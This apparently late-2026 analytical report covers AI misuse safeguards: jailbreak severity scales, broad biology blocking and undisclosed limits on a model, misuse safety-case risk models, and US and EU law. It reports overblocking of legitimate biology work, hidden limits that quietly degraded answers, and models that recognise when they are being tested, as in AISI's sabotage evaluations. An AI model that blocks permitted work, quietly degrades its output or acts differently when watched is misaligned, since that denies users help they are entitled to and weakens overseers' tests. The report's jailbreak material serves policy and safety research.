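The new classifier blocks more of programmers' requests, which is justified only if the bypass could have uncovered harder flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss. If Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor, the extra blocks add very little security, but they may be justified if the government was right to worry. Testing the bypass on difficult targets would help show who was right and whether the classifier is worth keeping.

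### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no common scale for deciding whether the bypass was serious. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of one, which it had developed with its Glasswing partners. The draft covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards and scores each on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools can already do as much, or only an expert could tell which outputs work |
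| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone with little skill at prompting can quickly produce a working attack | The attack needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

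Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that takes an AI specialist a week to operate could still give that person hacking abilities that no other tool provides. Such a jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4: informational, low, medium, high or critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one (3 × 3 × 3).

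Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk. If one point on any axis triples the risk, for example, two extra points make it nine times as large, whether they come from one axis or two. But a sum can't represent a jailbreak that adds no risk, because a high score for discoverability would still raise the total. Anthropic deals with this by assigning level 0 to any jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain, however easy it is to find and use.

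Adding the scores can also hide important differences. A jailbreak that scores the maximum of 4 for capability gain and zero on every other axis has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. The first might enable one devastating attack, while the second offers modest help to many people. Anthropic therefore lets graders raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough on its own or if nobody can fix the weakness soon.

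Anthropic illustrates the importance of capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software. The vulnerability became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken an AI model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have learned of a way into many systems before their owners knew about it. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would provide no gain and fall to level 0, because the flaw is famous and every security scanner detects it.

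By the same reasoning, Amazon's bypass would probably score zero, because every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic published the draft within weeks of the suspension, so it's not surprising that the scale favours its side of the dispute. The principle is still sound, since a jailbreak does more harm when it gives attackers something new. But graders need to find out the most that a technique can unlock, because if they score only the example its finder submitted, they may give a zero to a jailbreak that could do much more harm.

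Because the scale rates jailbreaks relative to existing tools, it is also a poor measure of how well a company's safeguards work. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, some jailbreaks of Anthropic's models would drop to level 0 even though Anthropic's safeguards had not improved. The lower score would still be useful for deciding what to fix first, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead.

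### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its own scale in November. Tom's Hardware found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the scale before then.

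Its four scores have slightly different names but measure much the same things. The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood. Each score runs from 0 to 3, and together they give a rating from low to critical.

The larger changes concern capability gain. Anthropic's draft gives the highest score to output that matches or greatly helps an expert, while the Forum's version gives it to a jailbroken model that can carry out cyberattacks about as well as the same model without safeguards. The new definition is easier to test because a developer can give both versions of the model the same tasks, whereas measuring how much a jailbreak speeds up experts would require a trial with experts. OpenAI made this comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose CyberGym score barely dropped with its best jailbreak.

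Capability gain also limits how far the other scores can raise or lower a jailbreak's rating. This could prevent a very powerful jailbreak from getting a mild rating just because few people know about it, and a trivial one from getting a high rating just because it is widely known.

A company should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero in the Forum's version, under its usage policies and ordinary security ratings. If a model helps someone flood a website with traffic, for example, the attacker may gain nothing, because criminals already sell that service.

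Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* supports a common scale for jailbreaks by comparing it with CVSS, the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities. Neither vulnerabilities nor jailbreaks will ever disappear completely, so organisations need to agree on which to fix first. However, jailbreaks are less predictable than most software flaws. Kumari's *Explained* points out that a prompt that fails once may work when repeated, so a grader who tries a technique only a few times could underestimate it.

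Kumari also reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, not just on the jailbreak technique. The same technique might produce only text from a chatbot, but expose thousands of customer records if the model has access to a company's database. The Forum's four factors describe the jailbreak and what it unlocks, so a business would also need to consider what its own model can access.

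### Companies grading their own failures

Developers have reasons to grade their own failures leniently. A low score can save them from an expensive repair and embarrassment, and after June it might also help persuade the government not to suspend a model.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes how this affects outside testers. Gleave, one of its authors, leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. He and his co-authors write that laboratories listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. FAR.AI would benefit from rules that gave outside testers more influence, but its complaint also reflects long experience with these companies.

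A shared scale would make disagreements more specific. A researcher could challenge a company's score for capability gain instead of arguing about whether a jailbreak was "serious". But someone still has to choose the score, and the company usually knows the most because it has the unrestricted model, the usage logs and the other jailbreak reports. The Forum's definition of capability gain increases this advantage, because outsiders can rarely test the model without its safeguards.

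Anthropic has offered the US government early access to its models and their safeguards, and prompt reports of significant jailbreaks and their fixes. Officials could use that access to check the scores Anthropic gives jailbreaks. But Anthropic would decide which jailbreaks were significant enough to report, so it could leave out those it had graded too low. An outside body could correct this by regrading a random sample of all the jailbreak reports Anthropic receives.

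How quickly Anthropic responds to a jailbreak depends on its severity score. The company promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Techzine saw the proposed scale as part of Anthropic's bid to write the rules for the whole industry. The Forum's involvement makes the scale less dependent on one company, but the Forum's members still share an interest in rules that don't take their products off the market.

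### Blocking almost all of biology

Fable 5's biology safeguards were broader than its cyber safeguards. At launch, Anthropic blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable version of Claude. Both a patient asking what a blood test meant and a scientist studying a virus could be denied Fable's help.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Fable outperforms experts on some very complex tasks, and weapons work can look the same as legitimate research. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A hostile laboratory could describe its work as similar vaccine or drug research.

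Anthropic says that waiting for a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Biologists would have been without Fable during that time anyway, so the broad classifier left them little worse off than a delay would have. Programmers and other users would have had to wait for no benefit to themselves. It matters more whether Anthropic could have started work on a narrower classifier earlier.

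On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests. By then, Fable had been available for around 40 days, excluding the suspension.

Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The company checked that the new version still generally blocked dangerous content, but didn't state in its announcement how much more of that content now gets through. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the old classifier's extra blocks had provided any protection or were just mistakes.

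The change mainly helped patients, students and healthcare workers. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Researchers in these fields have the most to gain from Fable's abilities, but they also ask the questions that most resemble preparations for a weapon. A more accurate classifier can help them only to a limited extent, because their legitimate requests contain dangerous information.

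Anthropic has responded to overblocking with a trusted access scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals versions of Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards. This should help established laboratories if the checks are quick and reliable. Students, independent scientists and small companies in countries where Anthropic can't easily verify people may still have to use a weaker model.

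It is hard to compare companies on how much their safeguards hinder legitimate users. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that tries common jailbreaking methods. Because the index scores both, a model can't do well by refusing everything. But refusal rates can miss cases like that of the biologists using Fable, who got answers from a weaker model. To measure what they lost, testers would have to compare those answers with the ones Fable would have given.

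### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models at release without telling users. It withdrew the undisclosed limits within days. According to TechDefused, Anthropic told users that they "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why". It promised to reduce unnecessary obstructions but kept some limits on requests about frontier AI development.

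One purpose of the limits was to stop competitors from distilling Claude. Academics and industry observers told TechDefused that the limits protected Anthropic's commercial position as well as safety. The two motives are hard to separate because Anthropic's competitors are among the people most likely to ask how to build an advanced AI model. When a company discloses its limits, customers can at least judge whether the stated danger justifies them.

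When a model refuses openly, users know they haven't got what they asked for, and they can rephrase the request, complain, or go to another company. A hidden limit may make the answer worse while the user believes it is the best the model can do. For example, a researcher testing two ways of training a model might ask Fable to write the code for both. If a hidden limit spoiled only one of the programs, the researcher could reject the better method without suspecting the cause.

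The damage can also spread to requests that the limit doesn't affect. Once users know that a model sometimes gives deliberately worse answers without warning, even an ordinary error in a legal summary might look like the result of a hidden restriction. Because users don't know the limit's boundaries, they can't work around it as they can with subjects that a model openly refuses.

Hidden limits also interfere with safety testing. If a model could solve 90% of a set of AI research tasks, but a hidden limit spoiled a fifth of those solutions, an outside tester would measure 72% (0.9 × 0.8) and underestimate how much the model could speed up AI development. The developer would also learn less about its mistakes, because people rarely report false positives they can't see.

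Secrecy has a security advantage because it denies attackers the feedback that made Sun and colleagues' simulated attacker so successful. Quietly lowering the quality of answers would also give a company that was copying the model worse training data. But every honest user who triggered the limit by accident would also get worse answers without being told.

Anthropic's notices about blocked cyber requests are a better compromise. They tell users that another model will answer, so users don't mistake its work for Fable's, without having to reveal the exact score or phrase that triggered the block. An attacker still learns that the request failed, but must send more requests to use that information, which account-level monitoring may notice.

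## The misuse safety case: how to argue that safeguards are sufficient

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after deciding that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, but it published no estimate of how much risk remained. A safety case would have to justify that decision step by step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer of a weak model can argue that it couldn't help with anything catastrophic, but if the model is more capable, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the risk low enough.

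Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote an argument of this kind for an imaginary developer. Several of them work at AISI, which usually reports how many hours its experts need to break a model's safeguards. The paper's method converts those hours into an estimate of yearly harm that the developer can compare with a limit.

### Measuring the effort

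The developer first chooses a harm, a way to measure it (such as deaths or financial damage per year) and a limit. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and count a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer must therefore also show that the model adds no serious risk through experts, state-backed groups or other kinds of attack.

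Specialists then write harmful requests that cover each stage of the attack. They keep the requests from the staff building the safeguards, who might otherwise tune them to the test. Red-teamers try to get answers in any order and with any wording, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. This produces a curve for each red-teamer showing the number of requests answered against hours of work.

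Bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer only tells them when they would have lost an account, and adds the time needed to replace it to their total. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Suppose a red-teamer gets ten answers in 20 hours and would have lost four accounts on the way. If each account takes 15 hours to replace, the total is 80 hours. If an attacker can buy a stolen account in an hour, the total is only 24 hours. The second team can't legally buy stolen accounts, so experts have to estimate how much time that would save.

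The imaginary developer also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can use only about three answers a day, but a red-teamer with a new jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next update. In the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three successful answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

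### From effort to risk

The risk model estimates the harm that the safeguarded model adds to what would happen without it:

added harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the safeguarded model − chance of success without the model)

Both chances are averages over attackers who give up after different lengths of time. Safeguards reduce the chance of success by using up attackers' time. If an unprotected model gives someone a 4% chance of success after six months, and the safeguards delay that person by another six months, the chance reaches 4% only after a year, when many people will have given up.

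Taken literally, this calculation can make a heavily safeguarded model look worse for an attacker than no model. A sensible attacker would stop using it, so the developer shouldn't count the difference as a reduction in risk.

### An invented example

Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year at an attack that causes $1 billion of damage when it succeeds, and the developer's limit on added damage is $100 million a year. Suppose also that for each month of useful work with the model, an attacker spends another month finding jailbreaks and replacing banned accounts. An attacker who persists for 12 months therefore gets six months of useful work done.

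| When the attacker gives up | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 months | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| After 6 months | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| After 12 months | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.35% | 2.5% | 0.76% |
| Expected damage per year | | $70 million | $500 million | $152 million |

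The safeguarded model adds $82 million a year ($152 million − $70 million), which is below the limit. Without safeguards it would add $430 million. The next table shows how the $82 million changes when one input is wrong by a factor of two. For the delay, the chance of success is assumed to rise linearly between the known points.

| Input | Added damage if the input is halved | Added damage if the input is doubled |
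|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | $41 million | $164 million |
| Damage per success | $41 million | $164 million |
| Chance of success without the model | $117 million | $12 million |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | $6 million | $234 million |
| Delay caused by safeguards | $198 million | $8 million |

The unprotected model's chance of success has the largest effect, followed by the delay. However, the estimated number of attempts may be wrong by far more than a factor of two. If the true number is between 5 and 100, the added damage is between about $20 million and $410 million.

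The delay can also change faster than any other input, because a jailbreak can spread in a day. If an attacker needs one month to find a universal jailbreak and faces no further delay, the added damage rises to $302 million. If the jailbreak takes only hours to find, as AISI's did for GPT-5.5, the added damage would be close to the unprotected model's $430 million unless bans or repairs slowed the attacker down.

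The chance of success without the model includes help from other companies' models. If a rival's poorly protected model doubled this chance, the expected damage without the developer's model would rise from $70 million to $140 million, and the damage attributed to the developer's model would fall from $82 million to $12 million. A developer can therefore pass more easily when other companies' safeguards get weaker.

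### Repair within a month

More people will look for jailbreaks after a model's release than before it, so Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep testing the safeguards after release. Its members can search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. If the tests predict that risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the model. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the paper, suggests a standing jailbreak bounty as another way to test the safeguards continuously.

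Most novices would need much longer than a month to carry out an attack. Clymer and colleagues simulated a release in which novices start at different times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk rose quickly at first, because people already partway through an attempt began to progress faster, and then levelled off. With the paper's example settings, it still took three months for risk to exceed the limit.

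The paper calls the one-month period arbitrary and acknowledges that it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The method is also hard to apply to harms that take only a few requests, so it would have been little use for Grok's image editing, where one request was enough to harm someone.

The simulation also covers only one collapse. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 up to its launch. If a new jailbreak appeared as soon as the developer had fixed the last one, attackers would have a working method for most of the year, even though every repair met the deadline. Continuous testing should reveal this, but the developer's only remedy might be to restrict access.

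### Weak points and replies

Red-teamers may not resemble real attackers, so Clymer and colleagues propose making them stronger than novices. The developer hires people with proven skill at getting past safeguards, pays them for success, replaces those who do much worse than the others, and excludes anyone with shares in the company. Red-teamers can also pick the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs answers to particular ones. These are good precautions, but a novice can use a jailbreak that an expert has published. Novices can also get help directly. The Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed had trainers to call when a chatbot refused, and the model doesn't account for this because it assumes that attempts are independent.

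The developer also has to guess the number of attempts, which the model keeps the same with or without the AI. If a capable chatbot led more people to try, raising the number from 20 to 25, the added damage in the example would rise by almost half, from $82 million to $120 million, because all the damage the extra five people caused would count as added harm.

Experiments could replace some of the other guesses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research should measure uplift with human participants, and that current evaluations rely too much on static benchmarks and red-teaming. A trial could give one group an unprotected model and another group ordinary tools, then compare their progress on harmless stand-ins for parts of an attack. This would improve estimates of how likely attackers are to succeed with and without the model, but it wouldn't show how many people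 would attempt a real attack or how long they would persist.

Rare catastrophes provide almost no data for checking the result. In the example, the safeguarded model has an 86% chance of no successful attack in its first year. The unprotected model still has a 61% chance, even though its expected number of successful attacks is more than three times as high. A year without a successful attack is therefore very weak evidence that the safeguards work. The average damage is also hard to estimate if a few attacks cause most of it. If 99 attacks cause $100 million of damage each and one causes $90 billion, the average is about $1 billion, but someone who had seen only the smaller attacks would estimate $100 million.

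Clymer and colleagues say their model is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and recommend cautious assumptions where the evidence is poor. They also warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Their defence is reasonable if the developer publishes a range of estimates and shows which inputs the range depends on. A single figure such as $82 million would look far more precise than the evidence justifies.

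The most serious weakness is that the developer writes the case. It also selects the experts, whose judgement is the only evidence listed for several claims, including that the requests are representative and that the risk model's inputs are cautious. A developer that wants to release a product could get under the limit by choosing 15 attempts instead of 25, and nobody could prove it wrong. Barring red-teamers from owning shares doesn't remove this conflict of interest. Written assumptions would at least give an outside reviewer something specific to challenge, but the proposal gives no reviewer the power to reject the case.

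The developer has to show that the model behaves in tests as it does in normal use, and this supporting claim has also become harder to defend since 2025. Clymer and colleagues thought models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. OpenAI reports that in AISI's tests of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research, the model showed awareness of being tested in 3.2% of one set of runs and 9% of another. A developer now needs direct evidence that its model refuses harmful requests in normal use as well as in tests, although these results don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses them only in tests.

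### What developers and governments do now

No existing practice or law covered here includes the whole procedure. The table compares the proposal with OpenAI's reports, AISI's testing, an Illinois law whose audits begin in 2028, and the European Union's code for the most advanced models.

| | Harm and attackers | Test of safeguards | Estimate of risk | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal | One kind of harm, caused by novices | Hours needed to get answers, plus time lost to bans | Yearly harm, compared with a limit | Continuous testing, repair within a month |
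| OpenAI's safeguards reports | Specific attacks and kinds of attacker | Automated search and outside testers | No figure published | Continuous testing and repair, no published deadline |
| AISI's tests | Requests that the developer's policy forbids | Working time that experts need | None | More tests if the developer cooperates |
| Illinois law | Minimum casualties or damage set by law | Outside audit of compliance | Developer's own assessment | Incident reports within 72 hours |
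| EU code | Systemic risks | Independent evaluation, with exemptions | Likelihood and severity of each risk | Continuous assessment of safeguards |

OpenAI comes closest to the proposal in defining the danger. Its internal Safeguards Report for GPT-5.6, of which it published a summary, covers both novices making known biological weapons and experts modifying them. OpenAI also reasons much as Clymer and colleagues do. It expects someone developing a weapon to need repeated, tailored help, so frequent refusals and bans would slow that person down. But OpenAI calls this a hypothesis, and the summary doesn't estimate how much time an attacker would lose.

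Most of OpenAI's published figures don't measure how long an attacker would need to get past its safeguards, which the risk model requires. To prepare for more dangerous future models, OpenAI created six test tasks based on new kinds of biological threat, and its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used on those tasks. That catch rate alone isn't enough to estimate the time, which also depends on what happens after a prompt is blocked. An attacker who can retry without penalty could get past the safeguards in minutes, but it could take weeks if every blocked prompt risks the loss of an account that takes days to replace.

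AISI's pre-release tests, run by skilled testers who don't work for the developer, better measure the effort a jailbreak takes. But the tests are voluntary, and their results don't show how much harm would follow from a jailbreak that takes six hours to find. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which covers only known or easily found jailbreaks, takes less work to check, but passing it doesn't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable.

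Fixing safeguards after release still depends largely on company promises. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, and it has a rapid response team. Anthropic bases its response speed on a jailbreak's severity score, but these scores don't set a level of total risk at which the company must restrict access. According to Gleave et al., only these two frontier developers have a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and neither guarantees that it will act on the reports.

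Companies share some abuse signals through the Frontier Model Forum, mainly about attempts to copy their models. Sharing signals about weapons projects would help with an input that the proposal handles poorly. If several companies recognised the same banned person, that person would need more time to get a new account elsewhere. The companies could also pool their records of serious attempts, which would be a better starting point than a guess.

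### What the law requires

Most risk management by AI companies is still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, although 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and a few jurisdictions have begun to make such practices legal duties. Illinois has gone further than other American states by requiring outside audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, it requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. The act defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

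The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. These rules address the conflict of interest better than the proposal does. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's framework requirements. The law requires developers to set thresholds and apply safeguards but doesn't specify how strict either must be, so a company with a weak framework could apparently pass by following it.

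The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons counts, but cyberattacks count only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The Claude Code espionage campaign might not have qualified even if it had caused that much damage, because people approved its main steps. The law also excludes information publicly available in a similar form, which resembles the proposal's comparison with a world without the model.

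Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York also allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days. Under the Illinois law, misuse becomes a critical incident only once the catastrophic risk has caused harm. A universal jailbreak that has not yet caused harm doesn't seem to qualify, though under the proposal its discovery could start the one-month repair deadline.

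The penalties are modest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. Publishing the auditor's findings may put more pressure on companies than the fines do, although companies can redact trade secrets and security details.

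Other American governments are considering similar rules. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea. Licensing would give auditors a reason to be strict, because lenient ones could lose their business.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Its voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply, and the European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. CSET considers that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

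The code is closer to the proposal than the Illinois law is, because it asks companies to judge the risk itself. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign it commit to estimating how likely and how severe each systemic risk is. They must also have independent outside evaluators test each model, unless they show that it is about as safe as one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator. In *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods and that they should keep assessing whether their safeguards work.

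A company could use a misuse safety case to meet several of these commitments at once. The EU has stronger enforcement powers than Illinois. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order its recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission could ask to see a developer's risk estimates and question its assumptions about attempts and delays before anyone was harmed.
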